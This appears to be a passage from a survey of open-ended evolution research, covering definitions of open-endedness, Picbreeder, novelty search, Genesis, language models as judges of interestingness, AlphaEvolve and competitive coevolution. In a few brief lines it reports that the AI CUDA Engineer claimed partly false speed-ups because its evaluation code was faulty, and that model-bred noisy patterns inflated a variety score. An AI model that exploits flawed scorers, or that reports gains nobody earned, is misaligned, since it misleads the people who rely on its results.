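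The test later proved easier to pass than it looked. *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (Maley) built toy models to pass it. In one, "parasites" with 32-bit genomes spread over a grid of unchanging "hosts" and displaced neighbours that matched the local host less well. Its activity was unbounded for as long as the grid had room, although this finding partly relied on extrapolating the curves. Maley concluded that "no one would be satisfied" with the model as an example of open-ended evolution, because its niches came from outside the model and its products would never surprise anybody. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon) reported that a much richer simulation called Geb also passed.

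A similar dispute arose over other criteria. In 2019, Hintze presented a simple system that was supposed to meet every proposed requirement, and argued that researchers should concentrate on defining complexity and diversity instead. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, agreed that those definitions matter but maintained that open-endedness is worth studying in its own right.

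### Four necessary conditions

In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) proposed four conditions that any open-ended evolving system must meet. They built a simulated world, Chromaria, to test these conditions. Its creatures are coloured shapes that each get one attempt to "plant" themselves somewhere.

| Condition | On Earth | In Chromaria |
|---|---|---|
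| Individuals must meet a minimal criterion, and not a trivial one, before they reproduce | Developing working reproductive organs | Planting where the surroundings match the creature's own colours |
| New individuals create new ways to meet the criterion | Trees made giraffes possible | Planted creatures give later ones new colours to match |
| Individuals decide where and how they interact with the world | Giraffes head for the trees | A neural network steers each creature and decides when to plant |
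| Size and complexity have no limit in principle | Only the size of the universe limits them | The genomes for body and network can keep growing |

Soros and Stanley deliberately left fitness off the list. A minimal criterion admits or excludes each individual without ranking it against the others, and they argue that any ranking might discard a stepping stone whose value nobody can foresee. In Chromaria, every creature that plants successfully gets a turn to reproduce. Evolution cannot start unless the first creature already meets the criterion, so they used novelty search to find one.

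They tested the condition about new opportunities by making creatures unable to sense each other, which left only the original background and coloured border to match. They ran ten restricted worlds and ten unrestricted ones, from two different starting creatures, for 50,000 reproductions each. Creatures spread into new places and took on new colours in every unrestricted world and in none of the restricted ones. With one starting creature, the variance in the creatures' positions was 1,273 in the unrestricted worlds and 380 in the restricted ones. With the other, it was 1,579 and 625.

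The result is clear for Chromaria, but the experiment tested only one of the four conditions. Variance in position is also a limited measure because the world is a square of fixed size. It can show that a run produced more variety, but not that variety would keep increasing. The genomes could grow, but each creature's network had at most 30,448 connections. Soros and Stanley left open whether the four conditions together would be sufficient.

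### Novelty and learnability for an observer

Neither approach applies easily to a system that does not evolve. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness for any system that produces a series of artifacts, which may be organisms, game strategies or academic papers. An observer watches the series and tries to predict what will come later. The observer's error, ℓ(t, T), is the error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E stands for its average over any randomness in the system. The series is novel if

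for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be a later artifact that is harder to predict. The series is learnable if

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

which means that seeing more of the series always makes any given later artifact easier to predict. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if both hold. Hughes and colleagues quote Lisa Soros's informal version, that an open-ended system surprises us "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

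Suppose an observer's error is always T − t.

| Artifacts seen | Error for artifact 4 | Artifact 5 | Artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors increase along each row, so the series is novel, and decrease down each column, so it is learnable. The observer keeps learning but never catches up. But the definition doesn't require the errors to grow without limit. A row of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on would also count as novel, although the artifacts would soon be almost equally surprising.

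Hughes and colleagues let the choice of error measure determine what counts as "interesting" and do not define the term separately. For example, a student reading a laboratory's papers would try to predict the methods and ignore the fonts.

### Five test cases

The following table applies the three approaches to five systems. Of these systems, Bedau and colleagues classified only the fossil record, and Soros and Stanley judged only life on Earth. Hughes and colleagues discussed noise and AlphaGo, and treated biological evolution and human technology as open-ended. The remaining entries are inferences from the definitions.

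| System | Unbounded activity | Four conditions | Novelty and learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen of random noise | No | No | No |
| Program that counts upwards | No | No | Depends on how the observer predicts |
| AlphaGo improving at Go | No | No | Yes for an expert, for a limited time |
| Life on Earth | Yes | Yes | Probably, but nobody has measured it |
| Human technology | Probably | Depends on what counts as an individual | Yes, while people can follow it |

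**Random noise** on a screen never repeats a picture, so a definition based on novelty alone would count it as open-ended. The first two approaches rule it out because it has no inheritance, selection or minimal criterion. It also fails the observer's test, because once an observer learns that every dot is equally likely to be black or white, each picture is as unpredictable as the last. Hughes and colleagues add a variant in which somebody keeps switching the screen to an arbitrary new kind of noise. That would be novel but not learnable, since the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next.

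**The counting program** also produces something new at every step, and its numbers get longer. If it keeps all its numbers, diversity grows without bound, but it would grow just the same in a neutral shadow, so none of the activity is adaptive. An observer who spots the rule "add one" can predict every number and finds nothing novel. A cruder observer might always predict the average of the numbers so far. After seeing 1 to 9, this observer predicts 5, which is off by 15 for the number 20 and by 25 for 30. After seeing 1 to 19, the observer predicts 10, and the errors fall to 10 and 20. Later numbers are always harder to predict and a longer history always helps, so for this observer counting is open-ended forever.

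The definitions differ most on whether AlphaGo is open-ended. Go experts can improve by studying its games, and during training it kept producing strategies that beat people who had done so. But it trains only a few networks of fixed size, so it has neither growing diversity nor unlimited complexity. Go also has a finite number of strategies, so AlphaGo must eventually stop producing new ones. Producing new strategies also doesn't guarantee that a system explores its whole subject. Other researchers found strategies that beat copies of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

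Life on Earth meets the four conditions partly because Soros and Stanley designed them to fit it. They took nature as the clearest example of open-endedness, so a condition that excluded it would not have been credible.

**Human technology** has been measured directly once. In *Darwinian evolution of culture as reflected in patent records*, Buchanan, Packard and Bedau analysed more than three million US patents from 1976 to 2009. They treated a citation as a form of reproduction and compared the real patents with a shadow model in which each patent cited earlier ones at random. The most cited real patents received orders of magnitude more citations than any in the shadow model, so chance alone can't explain their success. These patents covered inkjet printing, stents and a method of copying DNA, and each made many further inventions possible, much as trees made giraffes possible. The study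 is good evidence of selection but weaker evidence of growing diversity, because diversity must rise if old patents are never removed from the count. Technology meets the four conditions if the individuals are inventors or companies, but not if they are the inventions, because inventions don't decide where they go.

### Does dependence on an observer make it subjective?

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the role of the observer with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find every design new but could learn nothing from them. An engineering student would find them both new and instructive, while an alien with vast knowledge of flight might understand them all without being surprised by any. Only the student would find the system open-ended. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts this definition but notes that it introduces subjectivity, and other researchers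 have doubted that anyone can measure open-endedness objectively.

Hughes and colleagues reply that the question has a definite answer once the observer is fixed. Toxicity is similar, since a dose that kills a mouse may not harm a horse, but its effect on each animal can be measured. The observer could be a group of people asked to predict the system's outputs, a language model acting as judge, or a prediction program trained on the series of outputs. The error measure must also be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system, or an observer could ignore the outputs and make up more interesting ones.

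This reply makes the property measurable but doesn't settle which observer to use, and the counting program shows how much that choice matters. Hughes and colleagues suggest that all "reasonable" observers might eventually agree, if being reasonable means predicting roughly as Solomonoff induction does. This idealised method considers every computer program consistent with the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Such an observer would quickly find the counting program's rule, "add one". But in time it would also work out the rules of any deterministic simulation, however inventive the output, and be surprised less and less. No person or machine can predict that well. For most purposes the sensible observers are the people who are meant to benefit from the results, and anyone who claims a system is open-ended should name them.

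Forgetting also limits what can be open-ended for people. Someone reading Wikipedia in a suitable order would keep finding harder and more surprising articles that built on earlier ones. But once they had forgotten what a derivative is, having read more articles would no longer help with the next one on calculus.

The activity statistics also depend on a person deciding what the components are, and the same system can be in one class when the components are genes and another when they are bodies. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged that the statistics would not directly register a new kind of component that nobody had thought to count.

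### Why no finite run can prove it

All of these definitions concern behavior over unlimited time, so a finite run can't establish whether a system meets them. The limits in the activity test don't depend on any finite initial period, so a million generations of growing diversity are compatible with all three classes. The observer's test requires every artifact to be followed by a less predictable one, but a run can't show what would follow its last artifact. A simulation that has produced new creatures for a year may never produce another. A dull run is also inconclusive, because a breakthrough might have come if it had continued.

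A proof that a system is open-ended has to come from its rules. For example, we can prove without running the counting program that it never repeats a number, provided it has unlimited memory. We can also prove that a program with finite memory is not open-ended if it is deterministic and receives no outside input. A computer with n binary digits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so such a program must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. With ten digits, that happens within 1,024 steps. With an ordinary computer's memory, it would take an extremely long time, but the eventual repetition still rules out open-endedness in the strict, infinite sense. *A Matter of Time* (2026) applies a related standard, under which novelty must keep exceeding what a fixed, finite description could generate.

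Maley pointed out that Earth is finite too, since the number of molecules limits the number of species, and therefore proposed judging systems only while they are still growing. Hughes and colleagues instead specify a time horizon, so that AdA, for example, was open-ended for about a month. Both solutions give up the word's literal meaning so that experiments can test the claim. Even by looser standards, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, consider building a credibly open-ended artificial system an open problem.

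### Genesis: evolution without a fitness function

Nature has no explicit fitness function, so removing it might seem to be the missing step. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, tested this with a population of 512 agents whose genomes can vary in length. Agents have to stay within fixed resource limits and pay an energy cost that includes the term

0.005 × (genome length)^1.5

A genome of length 100 carries a penalty of 5 units and one of length 400 a penalty of 40, so a long genome must provide enough benefit to offset its larger penalty. Pareto selection then chooses the survivors by energy efficiency, resources acquired and stability of interactions. A regulator adjusts the severity of the constraints to keep 70% to 90% of the population viable. An "artificial immune system" cuts back dominant lineages and reintroduces archived genomes when novelty falls too low.

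Sharma measured activity by the share of genome changes that lasted more than 500 generations, and called a run "sustained" if the median was at least 0.1. A stricter criterion for open-ended growth required the agents' complexity, measured by how poorly a description of them compresses, to keep rising. The third measure, how densely the agents cluster in their observable features, shows whether the population is still varied.

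In the main experiment, Sharma gradually removed an external fitness score over 10,000 generations. Activity continued in 7 of 12 runs, significantly more often than with random search, fixed constraints, novelty search or MAP-Elites. Without either the regulator or the immune system, the failure rate rose from 42% to over 90%. But complexity levelled off between 140 and 155 in every successful run, and no Genesis experiment has met the stricter criterion.

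Sharma then let agents release a lasting chemical into their surroundings, hoping that a changing world would create new opportunities. In ten runs the chemical worked normally. In ten others, agents incurred the usual penalty for releasing it, but no chemical appeared. After 50,000 generations per run, the agents' actions were equally complex in both groups (0.068), and the complexity of their bodies and behaviour was zero in both. Where the chemical worked, agents had changed their world but evolved no response to the change. In Chromaria, by contrast, a planted creature directly changed where others could reproduce. A third experiment added CPPN genomes and NEAT's protection of new species. Its two groups began to differ in genome size and number of species, but the experiment has covered only two starting points and 500 generations, too few to apply the test of lasting changes.

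Genesis is strong evidence that removing the fitness score is not enough. Five of the 12 runs failed to sustain activity, and the rest stopped gaining complexity. It is weaker evidence about evolution with no guidance, because Sharma removed the single total score but still chose three qualities for Pareto selection and a novelty threshold for the immune system. With only 12 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from 30% to 83%. Sharma also did not use a neutral shadow to check whether the lasting changes were useful.

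Definitions of open-endedness differ on whether a system must give up its fitness function. Soros and Stanley consider any ranking a risk, while Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended even though it is trained to win. Sharma's next version will let the physical laws of the simulated worlds evolve, with worlds reproducing in proportion to their sustained complexity. That would bring back a fitness function, but for worlds instead of agents.

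## Whether an open-ended goal can be written as a score

An engineer who wants a program to win at Go can write down what winning means. It is much harder to write down "keep inventing interesting things", and some researchers think a fixed score for such a goal would work against it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue that most ambitious objectives give no useful directions for reaching them. Their argument has four premises:

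1. A search reaches an ambitious goal only through a series of stepping stones.
2. Most of the stepping stones do not resemble the goal.
3. A score for resemblance to the goal ranks them low, so selection discards them.
4. Nobody can list the right stepping stones in advance, so nobody can award points for them.

They conclude that the more ambitious a goal is, the less it helps to score closeness to it, and they use the hard maze as a small-scale example.

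Evolution clearly needs stepping stones, because mutation changes a network a little at a time. The claim that these stepping stones don't resemble the goal is less certain. Lehman and Stanley point out that people look little like their flatworm ancestors, but a fast robot may well descend from slower robots that drove in the same way, as the Khepera wall-avoiders did after their 50th generation. Whether selection discards low scorers depends on the algorithm, and MAP-Elites keeps many of them. Gomez and Miikkulainen were able to list the stepping stones for hunting prey, so the premise that they can't be listed holds only for goals that nobody yet knows how to reach.

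The argument would also be circular if "ambitious" just meant "too hard to reach by following a score". A fair test needs goals that a search has already reached without following a score, and a website for breeding pictures provided such goals.

### Breeding pictures by taste

Picbreeder was a website, running from 2008 until about 2016, where visitors bred pictures much as people breed dogs. Each picture was drawn by a CPPN, a network that turns coordinates into brightness or colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and NEAT then produced the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could breed from it. The site had no overall goal. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) reports over 10,000 published pictures. They included recognisable faces, cars and butterflies, although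 most pictures that a CPPN can draw are meaningless blobs.

The best-known picture, the Skull, emerged after 74 generations. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A single visitor bred another picture, the Eye, in 12 generations, and nothing in the line looked like an eye for about the first seven. Earle and colleagues traced a car back through a frog, an eye and a face. Visitors who arrived wanting a particular picture often found the site frustrating.

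These family trees support the claim that stepping stones need not resemble the result, and so does a study of evolved sounds. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026), a classifier (a program that sorts its inputs into classes) scored the sounds, and the search kept a champion for each class. On average, 63.2% of new champions were offspring of a champion from a different class, compared with 17.9% in an earlier study. Some of the classes may sound alike, so some of these switches may have been between similar sounds. The experiment also shows that a program can score everything and still preserve stepping stones, if it scores for many goals at once.

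### Evolving the same pictures again

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, chose six Picbreeder pictures and tried to evolve them again, this time scoring candidates by their resemblance to the original. They used Picbreeder's own software, so the algorithm was known to be able to produce such pictures. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and did 20 runs per picture, each lasting up to 30,000 generations.

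The program described a picture by its brightness at 128 × 128 points and by the change in brightness between neighbouring points. For each of these numbers, with value c in the new picture and t in the target, it calculated

d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

and the score was

F = 1 − (average of all the d's)²

If every number is off by 0.1, d is 0.39 and the score is 0.85. If every number is off by 0.2, d is 0.63 and the score is 0.60. A run counted as successful if it scored above 0.75. The table compares the original Picbreeder networks with the averages for the successful runs.

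| Picture | Original: generations | Original: units | Original: connections | Successful runs out of 20 | New: generations | New: units | New: connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 3,774 | 19.5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 3,500 | 20.3 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 10 | 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 18 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 9 | 12 | None | – | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 25 | 75 | None | – | – | – |
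| Skull | 74 | 23 | 57 | None | – | – | – |

To check whether the formula was a bad measure of resemblance, Woolley and Stanley gave the program the correct wiring for Simple and let it evolve only the five weights. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, after 353 generations on average. Woolley and Stanley also argue that a better measure would have made the results worse, because it would have penalised the early ancestors of the Eye even more heavily. In the one run that reproduced the Eye, the intermediate pictures looked like the target, and the run took about 400 times as many generations as the visitor had.

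Some of the difficulty shown in the table must come from matching any given picture closely while the wiring is also changing, not just from lost stepping stones. Simple was a random picture from a first generation, so it had no ancestors for selection to discard. Six runs still failed to match it, and the successful ones took a median of 965 generations.

The final networks that Woolley and Stanley show have between 15 and 34 connections whatever the target was. Those that failed to draw the Skull have 22 to 29, about half as many as the original. Thirty thousand generations of NEAT with these settings may simply produce networks of roughly that size. This possibility also weakens Woolley and Stanley's explanation for the oversized networks, which is that a score for resemblance rewards local repairs, each of which adds a little structure, until the network is a patchwork.

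Later researchers have drawn different lessons from the failure on the harder pictures. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) concludes only that a search may miss opportunities if it relies on an objective alone. Earle and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which quality diversity helped evolution towards Picbreeder targets. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) argues, against Lehman and Stanley, that a search can solve deceptive problems without any explicit means of keeping its population varied.

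### The same picture from a different network

Gradient descent can copy the pictures that NEAT could not. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the networks for the Skull, the Butterfly and an apple as ordinary layered networks that perform the same calculation. They then replaced the weights with random ones and trained each network to reproduce its picture. After 100,000 steps, the pictures looked practically identical to the originals. All three attempts with the Skull's original sparse wiring got stuck. Resemblance was therefore a good enough score once the search had a gradient for every weight and a suitable network.

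The copies differ internally from the originals. Every unit in a CPPN has a value at every point of the picture, so researchers can draw each unit's activity as its own picture. In the evolved Skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and later units build on it, with separate units for features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the copy, symmetry appears only at the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores the same information in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

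They then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved Skull, one weight widens the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple, one weight swings the stem. In the gradient-trained Skull, every change produced meaningless distortions. This matters for open-ended search because a network whose small changes produce new skulls is a much better stepping stone than one whose small changes produce smudges, but both get the same score for resemblance.

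Kumar and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the difference. Picbreeder visitors' liking for symmetry, NEAT's small starting networks, and the appearance of symmetry in the Skull's line long before anything like a face may all have contributed. They suspect that having no fixed target mattered more than NEAT did, because Woolley and Stanley's networks also came from NEAT and were also untidy. That inference depends on how strong the evidence on network size is.

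Two studies from 2026 suggest that a fixed target need not produce a disorderly network. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the same three pictures by gradient descent. They measured order as the share of weights they could disturb while a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, still recognised the picture. Order peaked at a different number of layers for each picture and fell with more or fewer layers. It also depended on which connections remained. Repeatedly removing units that duplicated others cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left more symmetrical patterns, while three standard ways of removing weights produced networks that scored zero.

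Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead added a term to the score:

total error = error in the picture + λ × error in reconstruction

The reconstruction error comes from a second, small network that compresses and rebuilds the activity of the main network's units. It has too little capacity to rebuild irregular patterns, so the main network can lower its total error by making its patterns regular. With this term, some networks trained to draw the Butterfly had visibly more regular and symmetrical units, although the outcome varied with the random starting weights. The method also helped on a task with a clearer measure of success, a form of division using only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. A small network similar to a language model normally needed 98,000 training steps to reach 99% accuracy on problems it had not seen, but needed 8,000 with the best version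 of the extra term (medians of eight runs each).

This paper concludes that gradient descent may be able to produce orderly networks without an open-ended search, which is notable because Lehman and Stanley are co-authors. The finding removes one reason for avoiding fixed scores, at least in small networks. It does not help with finding a picture like the butterfly, because the target in all these experiments was a picture that Picbreeder's visitors had already discovered.

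### Scoring interest directly

If resemblance to a target is the wrong score, an engineer might try to score how interesting a result is. A score for novelty or unpredictability would favour random noise. Rewarding a program for improving its predictions excludes noise, but the program could still earn points for endless trivial variations, such as learning to stack eleven blocks after learning to stack ten. Penalising these variations would require a way to measure triviality.

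Each revised formula is still a proxy that a search can exploit. To check whether it works, someone has to look at the results and decide whether they are interesting, which is the judgement the formula was supposed to replace. People can stop revising only by accepting a formula despite its faults or replacing it with a judge.

Ordinary scores have a milder version of this problem. Krcah also had to watch the evolved creatures to discover that they were not jumping. But people agree on what a jump is, and the height of a creature's lowest point measures it fairly well. What people find interesting, however, depends on what they have already seen, so the fiftieth butterfly on Picbreeder was not a discovery like the first, even if the picture was just as good.

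### Language models as judges

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting, so it might serve as the judge. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2023) tested this with agents that learned by reinforcement learning. A program tracked which tasks an agent was getting better at. A language model was given a list of the tasks the agent could already do and judged which others would be interesting to learn next. In one experiment, in the survival game Crafter, the researchers added dull variants of the tasks, such as collecting more of the same material. Agents trained on tasks that they were improving at and that the model judged interesting did better overall than agents trained on random tasks or on whatever they were improving at.

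A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), removes the fixed list. Language models write new tasks as code, and a model compares each one with similar earlier tasks to decide whether it is interestingly different.

OMNI's result shows that a language model can recognise boring tasks that researchers have planted. It gives little evidence about whether the model could reliably judge what is interesting over thousands of choices with no list to work from. Earle and colleagues tested that by rebuilding Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the human visitors.

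The models had the same choices as people. At the start of a session, a model saw 100 published pictures and could continue from one of them or start from scratch. In each of 20 generations, it chose parents from 15 pictures. It then published one picture and gave it a title. Other copies of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5. The instructions described the site but set no goal. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and each setting had six runs, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

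The researchers used several measures to compare the collections. For recall, a program that compares pictures with words scored how closely the best-matching picture in each collection fit each of 1,824 everyday nouns. Visual variety is how widely the pictures spread in a space where similar pictures lie close together. Variety of meaning is the same measure applied to one-sentence captions that a model wrote for the pictures.

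| Who chose | Recall | Visual variety | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, with a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Picbreeder's visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

The model's choices made the pictures more recognisable than random choices did, but hardly more varied. Its collections included dozens of near-copies of a few shapes, such as foxes and fishbones. When it was given its previous ten turns instead of one, it published many almost photographic pictures of soda cans. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5 Pro and concentrated even more on perfecting a few forms. The models' pictures also changed in smaller steps than people's did. One picture of a car evolved from an abstract bird by way of a car seat,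 a dashboard and a bonnet ornament, so most of its ancestors already had something to do with cars.

Giving the model one of 1,000 short personality descriptions at the start of each session brought the scores close to those for people, and the score for variety of meaning slightly above theirs. But 10% to 20% of the pictures in these collections were dense, noisy patterns that no one could interpret. These patterns raised the variety score, probably because the captioning model described them in many different ways. Earle and colleagues compare the patterns to adversarial images, which cause a network to detect things that are not there. They suspect that many personalities had gradually shaped the patterns to satisfy different preferences at once.

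This is an example of the regress. The researchers used a model in place of human taste and measured the results with other models, but they still had to look at the pictures to find out that the best score was misleading. The program had not selected for the variety score; if it had, the noisy patterns would presumably have spread further.

### Taste and hindsight

One objection to using Picbreeder as evidence is that its visitors' judgments were a score all along. The objection has some merit, because visitors discarded most of what they saw. Picbreeder therefore can't show that evolution works without selection. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* even derives a fitness measure from their choices. It treats a picture as fit if people went on to breed and publish descendants from it, since this suggests that the picture was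 appealing and that its offspring offered something new.

But researchers can only calculate that measure afterwards, as biologists do when they count offspring. Visitors also disagreed with each other and changed their minds as new pictures appeared. Someone who liked a picture for its symmetry could pass it on to someone who saw the beginnings of a face. If this counts as a score, it depends on the person, the moment and everything already published. Researchers might train a model to imitate it, but nobody could have written it down in 2008.

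A more serious problem is that the Skull was singled out in hindsight. It took 74 generations of 15 pictures, or 1,110 pictures, while each of Woolley and Stanley's failed attempts to evolve it again went through 4.5 million. The 1,110 covers only the line that happened to lead to the Skull, which is why Picbreeder looks thousands of times more efficient. The records that Earle and colleagues used contain 9,758 published pictures, and visitors bred for slightly more than 20 generations per session on average. At 15 pictures per generation, the whole site must have shown its visitors about three million pictures, which is the same order of magnitude as one of the failed attempts.

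Woolley and Stanley also chose their harder targets because those images were among Picbreeder's successes. Most lotteries have a winner, but it would be unreasonable to test a lottery by asking last week's winner to win again. Picbreeder itself has produced the Skull only once, and a visitor who set out to breed it from scratch would almost certainly fail.

Woolley and Stanley accept this, noting that nature has never produced the same species twice in separate lines either. They reply that the result to explain is the steady supply of pictures people like, rather than the Skull. On that measure Picbreeder clearly did better, with thousands of appealing pictures for its three million, while most of the targeted runs ended with a poor imitation of one. However, people chose Picbreeder's pictures for their appeal, so judging the results by appeal favours Picbreeder. The experiment supports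 a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, which is that when evolution works by small random changes, resemblance to a complicated picture is a poor guide to reaching it.

### Simple criteria with complicated results

Biological evolution seems to be a counterexample to the argument that open-ended goals are hard to write as a score, because it produced eyes, wings and brains with reproduction as its only criterion. Lehman and Stanley deny that reproduction is the goal of evolution. They argue that if evolution were maximising reproduction, complexity would be a step backwards, because large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than bacteria. They think most innovation comes from finding new ways to live.

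An elephant competes for resources mainly with other elephants, not with bacteria, and the elephants that breed more successfully leave more descendants. A simple criterion like this can drive endless change when living things keep creating new circumstances in which to meet it. But this doesn't show an engineer how to write an open-ended goal, because someone who set the criterion "reproduce" four billion years ago would not have been asking for elephants and could not have predicted them.

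In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton make the related proposal that maximising a simple reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce general intelligence. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. None of these abilities needs a separate reward. The battery experiment is a modest example of the same effect, because robots learned to return to a charger that was not part of the fitness formula.

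The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Silver and colleagues describe what an agent would have to be able to do to earn the highest reward, but they don't guarantee how much experience it would need to get there. Lehman and Stanley focus on the search itself, which can fail to reach an intelligent agent even when that agent would get the highest score. The reward thesis also relies mostly on the environment to make intelligent abilities necessary, so a squirrel rewarded for avoiding hunger would learn very little in a bare room.

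AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, is a stronger challenge because it has produced results. Engineers give it a starting program and evaluation code that returns numerical scores. Gemini language models propose changes, the evaluation code scores each new version, and a database partly inspired by MAP-Elites keeps a varied set of good programs to build on. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which needs seven multiplications for 2 × 2 matrices, takes 49 when applied at two levels. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

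These objectives were ambitious by ordinary standards, and a search with an explicit score reached them, which counts against the strong form of Lehman and Stanley's claim. They assume a search that makes changes blindly and keeps whatever scores best. But AlphaEvolve's language models were trained on a vast amount of human mathematics and code, so they can propose large, coherent changes, and its database can keep programs that are not the current best. A score seems to stay useful for more ambitious goals when the changes are better informed.

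AlphaEvolve is much weaker evidence about open-ended goals. People chose every problem and wrote every evaluator, so the system never had to decide which problems were worth solving. Its evaluators also have to be sound. The AI CUDA Engineer worked in a similar way, and its speed-ups were partly false because of a fault in its evaluation code.

### Checking a result and stating it beforehand

A goal can be hard to score because success is hard to define, hard to recognise or hard to guide a search towards. A goal may present some of these difficulties but not others, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one.

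| Goal | Can someone state it beforehand? | Can someone check a result? | Does a known score guide the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply matrices in fewer steps | Yes | Yes, by calculation | Yes, with a language model proposing changes |
| Get through the hard maze | Yes | Yes | Distance to the exit misleads it; novelty works |
| Draw Picbreeder's Skull | Only after somebody has found it | Yes, by comparison | Resemblance works for gradient descent but failed with NEAT |
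| Keep producing interesting pictures | Only in vague terms | One picture at a time, by looking | No score has done so reliably |

For the maze and the matrices, an engineer can write a correct test of success before the search begins. If the score misleads the search, the engineer can change the search method and keep the test, as Lehman and Stanley did in the maze with novelty search.

A test for interesting pictures would have to cover discoveries that nobody has imagined. An engineer could substitute a definite goal, such as producing 1,000 pictures that nine out of ten people can name. A program could check that with a panel of volunteers, and a good system might achieve it, but the system would then have nothing left to select for. Lehman and Stanley argue that any single fixed goal stops progress, either early, because the goal misleads the search, or when the search reaches the goal.

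Removing the upper limit does not solve the problem. A system that earned a point for every nameable picture could keep earning points forever, but it would earn as much for its five-hundredth picture of a cat as for its first picture of something new. If each picture must differ from the earlier ones, the system needs a measure of difference, and the noisy patterns in the rebuilt Picbreeder scored very well on such a measure. The remaining option is to let the tasks and scores change during the run, so nobody has to specify them all at the start.

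## Evolving the tasks and objectives along with the networks

Engineers have tried three ways of letting the score change during a run. They can score networks against each other, so that the task gets harder as the opponents improve. They can also evolve the test environments or the objectives themselves. In each case the designer still fixes something, such as the rules of the game or the range of possible terrains.

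### Networks that compete

Under competitive coevolution, a network's fitness is relative, which means that it depends on the other networks in the population. Let r(x, y) be 1 if network x beats network y, 0.5 if they draw and 0 if x loses. In a population of n networks, the fitness of x is then

F(x) = [sum of r(x, y) over all other networks y] / (n − 1)

The designer doesn't need to know what good play looks like or prepare a series of harder stages. But the rules of the game and the definition of a win stay the same.

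A relative score can't show whether the networks are improving. The two players in each game split one point, so the population's average fitness is always 0.5, however well the networks play. To measure progress, engineers have to test networks against something outside the current population, such as saved opponents from earlier generations.

Coevolution can also cycle through the same strategies without improving. Suppose a large population plays rock, paper, scissors, with 60% always playing rock, 30% scissors and 10% paper. If a tie counts as half a win, paper scores an average of 0.65 per game, rock 0.60 and scissors 0.25, so paper spreads. Once paper is common, scissors scores highest, and once scissors is common, rock does. Rosin and Belew proposed in 1997 that networks should also play against champions from earlier generations, so that losing the ability to beat an old strategy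 lowers a network's score.

Another failure is a stalemate between mediocre players. If every network plays cautiously and draws, all of them score 0.5. A mutant that attacks clumsily, winning 30% of its games and losing the rest, scores 0.3 and disappears, even if a refined version of the same attack would win 80%. One side can also become too strong. If predators catch all prey immediately, every prey network gets the same score and selection can't favour the slightly faster ones. This is the bootstrap problem again, but it can occur partway through a run that started well.

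### Predators in a simulated ecology

Competition can also work without a calculated score. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated worlds with up to about a million squares and more than 60,000 agents, each with its own network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights. An agent needs water, energy and biomass, the material bodies are made of. An agent that has gathered enough can copy itself, with small random changes to the weights. It can also attack, which kills every agent in the nine squares in front of it. The victims' resources drop to the ground, where the attacker can eat them.

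The team compared agents that could see the squares around them with blind agents, using four runs of each kind per world size.

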